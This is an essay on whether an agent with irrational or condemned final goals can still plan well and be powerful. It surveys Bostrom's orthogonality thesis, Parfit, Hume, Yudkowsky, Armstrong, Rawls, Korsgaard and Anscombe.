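# Can an agent with irrational goals still be powerful?

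## Judging an agent's goals and predicting what it can do

An agent is anything that pursues goals, such as a person or, on many accounts, an animal, a firm or an AI system. We can judge whether an agent's goals are worth pursuing and how well it pursues them. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far these two judgments depend on each other. Some hold that certain goals are irrational in themselves, so that a person who pursued one with perfect consistency would still be making a mistake. If having an irrational goal is a sign of poor reasoning in general, then agents with such goals should be bad at planning, lying and gathering resources, and nobody need fear them much. If it isn't, the irrationality of an agent's goal is no reason to fear the agent less.

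Power here means the ability to bring about large effects in the world, even against resistance. Captain Ahab, in Herman Melville's *Moby Dick*, is a familiar fictional example of someone who uses power for a senseless goal. He hunts a whale across the oceans for revenge, and he understands his own condition, saying "all my means are sane, my motive and my object mad." The narrator adds that Ahab had lost none of his intellect to madness, and that he had far more force for this one end than he had ever brought to a reasonable one. Because Ahab is fictional, he is evidence only that people find this combination easy to imagine.

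### Goals and the means to them

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. Some papers, such as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), use "terminal" instead of "final". Suppose a man takes evening work to pay for a boat, and wants the boat so that he can be at sea, which he enjoys for its own sake. Being at sea is his final goal, and the work, the wage and the boat are instrumental goals. A goal can be both, as health is for most people, and an instrumental goal can become a final one, as money does for a miser.

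Instrumental goals are easy to criticise. If a man wants a boat so that he can go to sea, a friend can tell him that the boat leaks, or that a job on a ferry would get him to sea sooner. This kind of criticism doesn't apply to final goals, and philosophers disagree about whether they can be criticised in any other way.

### What "irrational" can mean

*Instrumental rationality* is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, whatever the goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly this. Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality* illustrates a failure of it with a smoker who decides to quit and then takes no step towards quitting. The standard applies to bad goals as well as good ones. Way observes that a man who decides, against his own better judgement, to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife is still under a kind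 of rational pressure to take the means to it. If he forgets to arrange a meeting, he has failed by this standard, even if it is better that he forgot.

*Structural rationality* is coherence among an agent's beliefs, intentions and preferences. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, describe someone who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. An observer can tell that these beliefs conflict without inspecting the eggs or deciding which belief the cook should drop. Weakness of will is a conflict between judgment and action. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, imagine a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to work on a conference paper.

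The smoker is also incoherent if he intends to quit, knows what quitting requires and does not intend to do it. But an agent can be coherent without being skilled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Her attitudes are coherent as she mixes the drink, but her plan will end badly because she is wrong about what the bottle contains.

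*Substantive rationality* is responsiveness to the reasons there are, including reasons for or against particular final goals. Kiesewetter and Worsnip give two examples of people who fail at it: one stakes their life savings on a horse race, and the other believes in astrology. Neither person's attitudes need conflict with each other. A critic of the gambler claims that there are strong reasons against the bet, which requires knowing something about the gambler's situation and taking a stand on what is a good reason for what. A *condemned goal* is a final goal that some standard of substantive rationality rules out.

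Philosophers separated coherence from responsiveness to reasons partly because of bad goals. In an example Kiesewetter and Worsnip adapt from Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983), Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver. If Jo does not intend to use a cleaver, Jo is irrational in some way. Darwall argued that Jo breaks only a requirement of coherence, which a plan can meet even when there is no good reason to carry out any part of it. Because such a requirement implies nothing about what anyone has reason to do, he rejected the conclusion that the intention to kill must give Jo a reason to use the cleaver.

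Philosophers use the word "irrational" differently. Some, including John Broome, hold that rationality is only coherence. They can agree that the gambler ignores good reasons, but they would not call him irrational for it. Kiesewetter and Worsnip leave open how much of this dispute is merely verbal.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

A much-discussed example of a goal condemned as irrational comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Bostrom quotes. Parfit describes a hedonist who cares greatly about how pleasant or painful his future experiences will be. He cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he cares about what he is feeling in the ordinary way. Parfit calls this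 pattern *Future-Tuesday-Indifference*.

Parfit's man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one in pain. He has no superstition about Tuesdays and knows that the calendar is a convention. Parfit includes these details to make clear that the man's indifference is simply how he cares and doesn't rest on any belief. Parfit calls it irrational because the man accepts the worse pain only on account of the day of the week, which is no reason to prefer it.

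Parfit's argument is about what we have reason to want, not about what minds can exist. He grants that the man is imaginary, and treats the case as a cruder version of the common habit of caring less about a pain the further off it is. He does not describe the man as slow or bad at arranging his affairs. Parfit was arguing against philosophers who hold that a desire cannot be rationally criticized unless it rests on a false belief, so he needed a man whose thinking was otherwise in order. If the man had been confused, they could have blamed the confusion rather than the desire.

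They follow David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason concerns truth and falsehood, and that a passion (his word for desires and emotions) cannot be true or false. He therefore held that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger. Hume allowed a passion to be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, like the fear of a burglar when the noise downstairs is the cat, or if the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he thought the fault lies strictly in the judgement and not in the passion. By this test nothing is wrong with the Tuesday man, because he has his facts right and gets the operation he wants.

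Philosophers also disagree about where practical reasons come from. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit rejects desire-based theories, on which all such reasons come from what the agent wants or would want after informed deliberation. He defends a value-based theory, on which they come from facts about what is worth achieving. He thinks the deepest disagreement is about reasons for having a desire in the first place, which cannot exist on a desire-based theory. The Stanford entry *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button is coherent. A desire-based theory implies that he ought to press it and a value-based theory presumably implies that he ought not to, but neither gives us reason to expect him to press the wrong button.

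### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He wanted this claim about which agents are possible to hold whichever side is right about reasons. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis were intelligence and the other final goals, nearly every point would stand for a possible agent, including a brilliant one whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to make as many paperclips as it can.

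The words "more or less" cover some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a very complex goal, because complex goals take up memory, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, and Bostrom does not infer that it would be easy in practice to build an intelligent system with any given goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis as the claim that there is no intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals. The thesis still has opponents. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for example, argues that evolved intelligence is full of values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs.

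Bostrom deliberately framed the thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality. He notes that some philosophers use "rationality" for something "normatively thicker", and gives the example of Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays. Parfit held that no fully rational agent could have this indifference, so he would have had a counterexample to the claim that any degree of *rationality* could go with any final goal. Bostrom takes no stand on whether the man is irrational and asks readers to grant only that he is not necessarily unintelligent. This wording avoids a dispute over definitions, but it does not show that readers should grant even that much. A philosopher who thinks that good planning depends on sensitivity to reasons for ends will not grant this.

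### Three questions about one agent

Suppose a hospital lets Parfit's man choose the day of his operation. Parfit says the man's preference is indefensible, while a follower of Hume says that we can't use reason to judge it. His competence is a separate matter, which depends on such things as whether he compares surgeons and remembers to arrange a lift home. A receptionist who has heard about his quirk doesn't need a theory of practical reason to predict that he will ask for Tuesday.

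An observer predicts what an agent will do from what the agent wants, what it believes and how able it is to act on what it wants. Whether the agent ought to want it doesn't improve the prediction, unless that is evidence about the agent's abilities. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a similar contrast between reasoning that explains and predicts events and reasoning about what one ought to do.

In ordinary speech, people can call someone a good spy or a good assassin without approving of him, as Rawls (1999) points out in *A Theory of Justice*. They mean that he has the abilities it would be rational to want in a spy or an assassin, given what spies and assassins do. To decide whether he is a good person, they would have to judge his cause and his motives. The example does not prove that equal skill could serve a final goal that nobody has any reason to hold, because an assassin may kill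 for wages, which he wants for ordinary reasons.

An agent's power depends on its resources and freedom to act, as well as its competence. A poor planner who inherits an army can do much more than an able planner in a locked cell.

### From a condemned goal to a weak agent

The suspicion that senseless goals make for weak agents rests on an inference with three steps:

1. Reason condemns the agent's final goal.
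2. So the agent is irrational.
3. So the agent will plan, deceive or gather resources badly.

Each line sounds natural after the one before, but "irrational" may change its meaning along the way. Condemning a goal supports a charge of substantive irrationality, which means that the agent fails to respond to the reasons against that goal. A prediction that the agent will plan badly needs evidence of instrumental irrationality instead. If the argument relies on both meanings, it equivocates and its conclusion does not follow.

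If "irrational" keeps one meaning throughout, the argument from an irrational goal to bad planning is incomplete. If it means substantively irrational, the Tuesday man is irrational, assuming Parfit is right, but it does not yet follow that he will bungle the trip to the hospital. If it means instrumentally irrational, bad planning follows almost by definition, but the objection to his goal no longer shows that he is irrational. If it means structurally irrational, someone would have to show both that the condemned goal clashes with the agent's other attitudes and that the clash does practical damage.

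The move from the first line to the second is also open to dispute. A follower of Hume rejects the first line, and a philosopher who equates rationality with coherence can accept it without accepting the second. Parfit holds that reasons depend on the facts while rationality depends on beliefs. Someone who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to jump. Similarly, an agent that pursues a goal that reasons count against might be ignorant of the facts rather than irrational. The Tuesday man knows the relevant facts, so he is a good test of the remaining step.

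An agent can have a goal that others condemn as irrational without being wrong about how the world works, so the goal does not by itself show that the agent is incompetent. Inferring incompetence from irrationality is appealing partly because substantive rationality covers beliefs as well as goals. A person who ignores evidence usually does plan badly, and an investor who trusts horoscopes will probably lose money. Hume's two senses of "unreasonable", holding a false belief and choosing the wrong means, also describe faults that spoil plans. In much of everyday life, then, "irrational" is a fair warning of incompetence, because the person it describes has made some error about how the world works.

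The argument that an agent with irrational goals cannot be powerful needs a further premise, namely that an agent that fails to respond to the reasons against its final goal will also be bad at prediction, planning and choosing means. One possible defence of this premise is that nobody can treat a thing as a means without seeing some reason for the end. Another is that a sufficiently good reasoner would examine its own goal and give it up if the reasons counted against it, so any agent that keeps such a goal is not a sufficiently good reasoner. Other defences hold that the goal would lead to other weaknesses, such as preferences that a rival can exploit or a failure to understand the people the agent has to deceive.

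A defence that covers only rational agents may not cover every agent that matters. A blog essay (Oxford University Press, 2015) raises the possibility that, even if all rational agents would come to share the same values, a "myopic machine" might be extremely efficient at satisfying its desires without being a rational agent.

If the premise is about every possible agent, one clear counterexample refutes it. A premise about what usually happens can survive counterexamples, but it needs evidence about actual agents, and even then it could justify only the prediction that an agent with a condemned goal will probably be weak.

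## The view that irrational goals leave competence intact

Several philosophers and AI researchers have argued that an agent could pursue a goal judged irrational and still plan extremely well. We can call this the separation view, because it separates how rational an agent's final goal is from how competent the agent is.

### Planning for grass and planning for meals

A planner predicts the results of each course of action open to it and picks the one that best achieves its goal. Bostrom bases his argument on the claim that this kind of search can serve any goal.

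Suppose an agent wants only to count as many blades of grass as it can in 100 days. By hand it counts 1,000 blades a day, or 100,000 in all. If it instead spends the first 20 days earning the money for a machine that counts 10,000 blades a day, it can count 800,000 in the remaining 80 days. Now suppose the agent wants to provide meals for hungry people, with the same time and rates. Cooking by hand gives 100,000 meals and getting a machine first gives 800,000, so getting the machine first is the better plan for either goal.

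More generally, suppose the agent has *T* days, works at rate *h* by hand, and needs *d* days to earn a machine that works at rate *m*. The machine is worth earning if *m* × (*T* − *d*) is greater than *h* × *T*. With the numbers above, this holds if earning it takes fewer than 90 days. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the units are blades or meals, or on whether either is worth having.

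The agent also has to get its facts right. The machine might not work, and the agent would then go back to counting by hand for the last 80 days and reach only 80,000. Earning the machine still gives the higher expected total if the chance that it works is better than 1 in 36. To estimate that chance, the agent has to learn about the machine and its sellers, and a grass counter needs an accurate estimate as much as a cook does.

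A false belief can spoil this plan in a way that a strange goal does not. An agent that thought 80 times 10,000 was 80,000 would keep counting by hand and lose 700,000 blades. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, on the explanatory website Arbital, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a sceptic who asks whether the arguments for separating goals from intelligence would also show that a brilliant mind could believe that 2 + 2 = 5. He replies that theorists can choose any goal when they describe an effective agent, but have no comparable designs that let them choose what the agent believes 2 + 2 equals.

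The example depends on the agent caring only about the total. If it wanted to count every blade with its own eyes, the machine would be useless to it. Other people might also treat the two agents differently. A neighbour might lend a machine to someone feeding the hungry but not to someone counting grass. The grass counter would then have less power, though its planning would be no worse.

### If moral beliefs can motivate

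Bostrom considers the objection that sufficient intelligence might bring certain beliefs with it, and that these beliefs might necessarily produce certain motives. For example, a very intelligent agent might realise that it ought to feed the hungry, and so start feeding them. The objection fails if Hume was right that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. To avoid relying on Hume, Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves.

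One possibility is that the agent has a desire strong enough to outweigh any motive its moral beliefs give it. This is compatible with *moral internalism*, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motive or reason to do it. An agent might have some motive to feed the hungry but keep counting grass because it wants to do that more. Only a stronger view, on which understanding what is right must override every other motive, would rule out this agent.

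An agent could also become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Some defenders of *moral realism*, the view that moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks or wants, may find this hard to accept. They can ask why a mind that discovers everything else would miss these truths. Bostrom answers that fully grasping them might require a faculty that planning does not need.

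The third possibility is a system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. Some philosophers would hesitate to call such a system an agent, and Bostrom suggests the more neutral term "optimization process". Theories about whether beliefs can motivate would not apply to it, but it might still steer events towards a goal, and its effects would be just as large whether or not it counted as an agent.

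Bostrom then supposes, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would comprehend them, and that anyone who fully comprehended them would be moved to act accordingly. An agent could still be excellent at prediction and planning while lacking some other faculty that full rationality requires. Bostrom can therefore agree that the agent fails important normative standards and still hold that it might be very powerful.

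This argument works only if an agent can plan well without the missing faculty. A tone-deaf engineer can design excellent bridges, but an engineer who could remember nothing for more than a minute could not. Bostrom's opponents can reply that responsiveness to reasons for ends is more like memory than like an ear for music. Bostrom doesn't prove them wrong, but they would have to explain how lacking this responsiveness would spoil a plan such as earning the counting machine.

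### Which goals the view excludes

Besides the limits of memory and the case of a mind that wants to be stupid, Bostrom mentions that an agent may not really have a goal unless the goal is connected to how it makes decisions. This connection might require processing power, and perhaps some intelligence.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and he defends a narrower version. He excludes all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. He finds it hard to see how an agent that wanted to be less efficient could have become capable. He also excludes goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent. An agent could not function as an intelligent being if describing its goal took five planets' worth of material, or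 if it needed twenty years each time it checked what its goal was.

An agent can, however, pursue an impossible goal. Armstrong's example is an agent that wants to disprove a basic rule of classical logic. It would soon realise that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. Yudkowsky's example is the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Nobody could do this, even for an enormous reward, so failing at it would not reveal a defect in the agent.

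These exceptions concern a goal's size, its achievability or its effect on the agent's own mind, and none of them excludes a goal for being pointless or wicked. The limit on complexity may even rule out worthy goals more readily than silly ones. "Count the grass" takes very little memory to store, while a full description of what makes human lives go well might take a great deal. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting grains of sand than one with human-like values.

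### Being paid for paperclips and wanting them

Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that aliens offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. They would ask how many paperclips each policy would produce and look for one that produced many. They would also remember to harvest crops and eat, since they couldn't make paperclips if they starved.

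Yudkowsky imagines aliens paying people to make paperclips. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would ask the same questions about how to make them, and the correct answers would not depend on why it was asking. His weak conclusion is that, since making paperclips is a manageable problem, some possible agent is good at it and wants nothing else. His strong conclusion is that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or confused about itself, and could be at least as good at making paperclips as the paid people would be.

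He connects this with Hume's observation that statements about what *is* the case seem to differ in kind from statements about what *ought* to be. Yudkowsky thinks that a paperclip maker could work entirely from answers to questions of the first kind, such as how many paperclips a factory will make, without holding any opinion about what is good. It could kill a person to use the atoms for paperclips without having any opinion of human life, even a low one. Its success would therefore be no evidence about whether paperclips are worth making, and a moral realist can accept that such an agent is possible while insisting that its goal is worthless.

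Some philosophers define intelligence as requiring reasonable goals, so they would not call the paperclip maker intelligent. Yudkowsky replies that the choice of definition has no effect on what the agent can do, including whether it can surround a star with machines that collect the star's energy.

The people in the story about the aliens have ordinary human reasons for wanting the money, which weakens the comparison. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake might have to be blind to how pointless they are, and that might damage the rest of its thinking. Yudkowsky accepts that his strong conclusion would then be false. The story shows that the task of making paperclips requires no special kind of mind, but it leaves open whether a mind that loves paperclips would have some special weakness, such as a tendency to drop the goal on reflection.

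### Whether such an agent could be built

To show that such agents could exist, Armstrong describes how to make them. In one classical design, the designer gives the agent a *utility function*, a formula that scores possible outcomes, and the rest of the program looks for the actions with the highest expected score. The designer can replace the formula without changing the rest of the program. Armstrong calls the orthogonality thesis trivially true of agents with this design. But he points out that many possible agents, including neural networks and human beings, have no separate formula to replace, so he needs further arguments for them.

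He also considers AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that tries to maximize a reward signal. A designer could link the reward to any measurable goal, and AIXI would do at least as well as any other agent of its type, apart from a fixed margin. No computer could run AIXI, though. Programs that approximate it exist in theory, but they would need absurd amounts of computing power.

To get from these ideal agents to real ones, Armstrong imagines asking an agent like AIXI to design a smaller agent that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. The designer could use its vast intelligence to make the smaller agent as effective as possible. The designer itself could never exist, but this doesn't matter because the argument only concerns whether a good design exists.

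Armstrong thinks anyone who denies the thesis must accept some very strong claims. There must be some goal for which this designer would fail. A human society would also fail to build an efficient agent with that goal, even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive. No training or evolutionary pressure could produce one either. And a rich society determined to achieve the goal itself could not pursue it effectively, which Armstrong says goes against everything we know about human nature.

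The imaginary designer is less persuasive than it looks, because an opponent can say that even the best possible grass-counting agent would be mediocre. The claim about human societies is harder for an opponent to accept, since people have organised themselves efficiently for many purposes. However, Armstrong allows that his society's motive might simply be a threat of destruction. Its members would then pursue the goal to survive, much as the people in Yudkowsky's story make paperclips to get rich.

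Armstrong proposes a way round this problem. A person with a gun to their head may work hard at whatever the gunman demands, and the gun does not make them any less intelligent. Armstrong would combine the gunman and the victim in one system. One part measures the system's progress towards some measurable goal and punishes the other part if there is none. The other part does the planning, and its only goal is to avoid punishment. The first part can be quite simple, because it only has to measure results. Armstrong compares this to employment, and observes that people have organised the logistics of genocides to earn money for their own purposes.

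Whether this system has grass counting as a final goal is debatable, because its planner's only goal is to be safe. Armstrong informally counts an agent as having a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points, which the system as a whole does. A philosopher interested in the planner's own motives might not be satisfied, but the system would count just as much grass either way, so the question makes little difference to its power.

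For agents more intelligent than any human, Armstrong imagines an *Oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. A less intelligent agent could ask the Oracle what would happen if it took various actions, then choose the one that best served its goal. Together they would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal, whatever it was. An opponent would have to say that nobody could build an Oracle, or that agents with the wrong goals could not use one. Armstrong finds this hard to believe, since any superintelligent agent must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and he sees no reason why changing its goal should remove this ability. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry, which implies that greater skill would not give it a new goal.

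Armstrong thinks his arguments support, but do not prove, the claim that people could build an intelligent agent with any goal they liked. He also thinks that high intelligence constrains an agent's possible goals very little.

### The grass counter and the coherent Caligula

Philosophers had already imagined capable people with strange or terrible ends, usually to make some other point. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls describes a man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He is otherwise intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Mathematics is a means for him, as the machine was for the agent with 100 days.

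Rawls invented this man to test a definition. He held that what is good for a person depends on the plan of life they would rationally choose with full knowledge of the facts and after careful thought. He also believed in what he called the Aristotelian Principle, that people generally enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as the activity becomes more complex. The grass counter is an exception to this principle, and Rawls used him to show that the definition would still work if the principle were false. If the man can enjoy nothing else, and nobody can change this, then counting grass is good for him.

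Rawls mentions the man's mathematical skill in passing and expects readers to imagine it easily. He was not trying to prove that strange goals are compatible with skill. The man's goal is also not irrational under Rawls's definition, so calling it irrational requires a different standard, such as Parfit's view that reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving.

A more disturbing example is the *ideally coherent Caligula*, named after the Roman emperor remembered for his cruelty. It is used to challenge *constructivism*, the view that what people have reason to do depends on their own judgements about reasons. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* gives the usual objection. If a perfectly coherent Caligula judges that he has reason to torture people for fun, constructivism seems to imply that he is right. The paper traces the example to a 1999 article by the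 philosopher Allan Gibbard on the work of Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, calls it a famous counterexample and defends a form of constructivism against it.

The philosopher Sharon Street, whose version of constructivism Barros largely adopts, discusses such "ideally coherent eccentrics" in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). A reader summarises part of her reply in the comments under exapologist's 2013 blog post, *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*. According to this summary, Street suggests that moral reasons may not be the same as the reasons a person has overall, so Caligula's conduct could be immoral even if he has no overall reason to stop. In a later passage that Carla Bagnoli quotes, Street accepts that on her view morality does not follow from practical reason alone.

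The critics who press this objection and the constructivists who accept its consequence disagree about whether Caligula has good reason to torture people, but both treat him as coherent. Kantian constructivists such as Bagnoli, however, ground moral obligations in rational agency itself, so they can deny that a fully coherent torturer is possible.

Even if he is possible, he might not be very capable. He could be perfectly coherent and still misinformed, like the woman who mistook petrol for gin. He might be wrong about the loyalty of his guards, for instance. To make him an example of competence, we have to add that he knows a great deal and plans well. We are then assuming that these abilities can go with his goal, rather than showing that they can.

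### From possible to likely

The separation view is most convincing as a claim about what is possible. Yudkowsky supports it partly by pointing to the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 such descriptions, so he thinks any claim that some mind has a given property has a great many chances to be true. A sceptic commenting on the Arbital page compares this to arguing that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. Yudkowsky agrees that the argument is not enough by itself, so he gives others. Even if many possible minds combine brilliance with a love of paperclips, we can't infer from this how many such minds will ever exist.

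Another doubt concerns efficiency. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says that the only robust argument he knows of applies to agents with unlimited computing power. Real agents might need more resources to pursue some goals than others. For instance, an agent might constantly have to work to stop its internal processes from spreading themselves instead of serving its goal. An agent that simply wanted to expand its influence would have an advantage because it could spend less effort on this.

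Small handicaps of this kind would not make an agent weak. In a rough model of Christiano's, two competing projects vary a good deal in productivity by chance, and a project with a 5 per cent handicap still has about a 48 per cent chance of being the more productive one. He also thinks that humane goals are much more likely than the goal of making paperclips to reduce an agent's competence. If he is right, competence depends on goals more than Yudkowsky believes, but the agents made less competent may be the ones whose goals we admire.

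How often capable agents have goals that people condemn depends on how agents come to have their goals. Armstrong begins his paper with a list of famous scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton. Some did real evil, such as Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme in the Second World War. Great ability and bad ends can therefore occur together, but Armstrong chose his examples for their variety, so they can't show how often this happens. He calls them only a hint that ability and goals are independent. He also expects particular teams to build the first human-level AIs using particular methods, and these teams will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. For them, he treats the orthogonality thesis mainly as a warning that making a system intelligent will not be enough to give it good goals.

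A strange goal can also be evidence of some other problem. Rawls says that if we met the grass counter, we would be surprised and would look for other explanations. Perhaps the man developed an aversion to other people early in life and counts grass to avoid dealing with them. He might then be a brilliant mathematician but hopeless at persuading anyone to help him. The separation view implies that a grass counter could lack this handicap, but most real ones might still have it.

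## The view that choosing means already depends on having reasons for ends

An agent that wants to count as much grass as it can in 100 days does better if it earns a machine first. Some philosophers, most of them followers of Immanuel Kant, doubt that this gives the agent any reason to earn the machine. They think means matter only because ends do, so an agent with no reason for its end has no reason to take the means. Others suspect that such an agent isn't choosing means at all. If they are right, a senseless goal might leave an agent unable to plan, and the combination of senseless goals and power that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe would be impossible.

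### Why anyone should take the means

The *instrumental principle* is the requirement to take the means to one's ends. Kant called its applications hypothetical imperatives, because they apply only to people who have a certain end. For example, someone who plans to go to law school must sit the admissions test, but only as long as they keep that plan. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, observes that most philosophers find the principle uncontroversial and argue only about whether reason requires anything else, such as morality. Her essay, first published in 1997, is about what gives the principle its authority.

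She begins from the premise that a rule can guide people only if they could also break it. As she reads Hume, a person's end is whatever he wants most, and his actions reveal what that is. Suppose a smoker decides to quit and then lights a cigarette. If his conduct reveals his end, his end was to smoke, and lighting the cigarette was a good means to it. He hasn't broken the principle, and nobody else could break it either. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, compares such a rule to the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who consults an almanac before he orders the sun to set.

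To allow that the smoker can fail to take the means to his end, a follower of Hume has to distinguish that end from what the smoker is about to do. One way is to say that his end is what he has *reason* to want, which openly assumes reasons for ends. Another is to say that he "really" wants to quit and that the wish for a cigarette is a passing distraction. Korsgaard replies that we still can't criticise him unless he *ought* to do what he really wants, and that rule is not only about means.

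*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* quotes two ways in which Korsgaard states the instrumental principle. It could mean that if you have a reason to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means. This version only passes a reason along from the end to the means, so something else must supply it. Or the principle could mean that if you are *going* to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means. This version gets a reason from a mere fact about what you are going to do, and Korsgaard thinks this needs an explanation that followers of Hume can't give. She concludes that reason can't require us to take the means to our ends unless it also requires us to have certain ends. According to the abstract of *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, it is therefore incoherent to hold that the instrumental principle is the only requirement of practical reason.

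Korsgaard argues that the authority comes from the person's will. A man can want a BMW for years without looking for a better-paid job, and he has not failed at anything. But to *will* an end, she writes, is "to give oneself a law", which includes prescribing the means to oneself. The Stanford entry *Instrumental Rationality* explains that, on her account, people who will an end must see it as good in some sense and think there is a reason to pursue it.

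Jean Hampton made a related argument in *The Authority of Reason* (1998). Followers of Hume often find it mysterious that anyone ought to feed the hungry whatever they happen to want, and not at all mysterious that someone who wants to count more grass ought to get a machine. Hampton argued that the "ought" about the machine is just as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as the "ought" about the hungry. (John Broome has a similar argument about what makes preferences coherent.)

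### Doubts about the argument

Hubin thinks the instrumental principle doesn't depend on having reasons for ends. He draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that a statute is valid if it passes the tests in the basic rule that a society accepts, but that it makes no sense to ask whether that rule is valid, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the standard metre bar in Paris is correct. Hubin similarly treats what an agent values for its own sake as a brute fact about the agent. These values are neither advisable nor inadvisable, but an action is advisable for the agent if it serves them.

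On this view the grass counter does have a reason to earn the machine, though only in a modest sense of "reason". Hubin says he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense. Korsgaard thinks a requirement needs more authority than that, and much of their disagreement is about how much it needs.

*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* reaches a conclusion close to Hubin's by following the thinking of a man who is determined to lose 20 pounds and comes to believe that he can do it only by giving up chocolate. His determination means he has to want to give up chocolate too. Because he keeps feeling the urge to eat some, he experiences this requirement as a demand. He can escape the demand by dropping the goal, but he faces it as long as he keeps the goal, even if he chose the goal only because he preferred it and knows that he ought to have chosen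 differently.

James Dreier argues the reverse, that nobody can respond to practical reasons at all without already being disposed to take means to ends. He adapts a story by Lewis Carroll about a tortoise that accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion. He imagines a person who has goals and knows what they require, but never takes the means to them. Giving this person another goal, such as being rational, would not help, because he wouldn't take the means to that either. Dreier then infers that all ultimate reasons are instrumental, but *Instrumental Rationality* points out that this doesn't follow.

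Even if Korsgaard is right, her account leaves more room for the grass counter than it seems to. Her conclusion that reason must require certain ends is about which ends are worth having, but her account of willing concerns only what the person *thinks* is worth having. Someone could wrongly believe that there is a reason to count grass, and he would then prescribe the machine to himself just as a cook would.

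Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that philosophers could give up the idea of instrumental rationality. When a person knocks before entering a friend's room, the knocking is itself a way of respecting the friend's privacy, not a means of producing that respect. Sylvan thinks that acting for the sake of what one values, as this person does, explains much of the reasoning that philosophers usually describe as choosing means. But the theory appeals to the agent's own values, so it is compatible with a person organising their life around grass.

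### Wanting a saucer of mud

Some philosophers have argued that a sufficiently strange goal isn't intelligible as a goal. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe suggested telling someone that you want a saucer of mud. They will probably ask what for. If you reply that you don't want it for anything, they may try to find out what is desirable about it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol, or delightful in some way, or you want something to call your own. Anscombe thought that if you reject every such suggestion, nobody can make sense of your claim to want the mud.

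Her test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the good an agent sees in a thing need not be moral, and the agent may be mistaken in seeing it there. In another of her examples, a group of Nazis who are certain to die soon set up a mortar to kill Jewish children nearby. One of them can explain that the site suits a mortar and that a mortar is the best way to kill the children. When asked why he wants to kill them, he says that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour this way. Anscombe accepts that this answer ends the questions. His goal is monstrous but intelligible, and he chooses his means with care.

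Rawls's grass counter also passes Anscombe's test, because he enjoys counting. So does Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, because on the other six days he wants to avoid pain. The test excludes only agents that can say nothing in favor of their goals, such as a paperclip maker that neither enjoys paperclips nor sees anything good about them.

In *Morality and Action* (1993), Warren Quinn described a person closer to this. He imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off, though not to hear music or the news. Quinn couldn't see how this state would give him even a weak reason to turn on a radio. Hubin agrees about the radios but thinks the example doesn't threaten followers of Hume, because they don't believe that merely being disposed to do something is enough for valuing it. For example, a professor who is disposed to fall asleep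 in department meetings doesn't necessarily value doing so.

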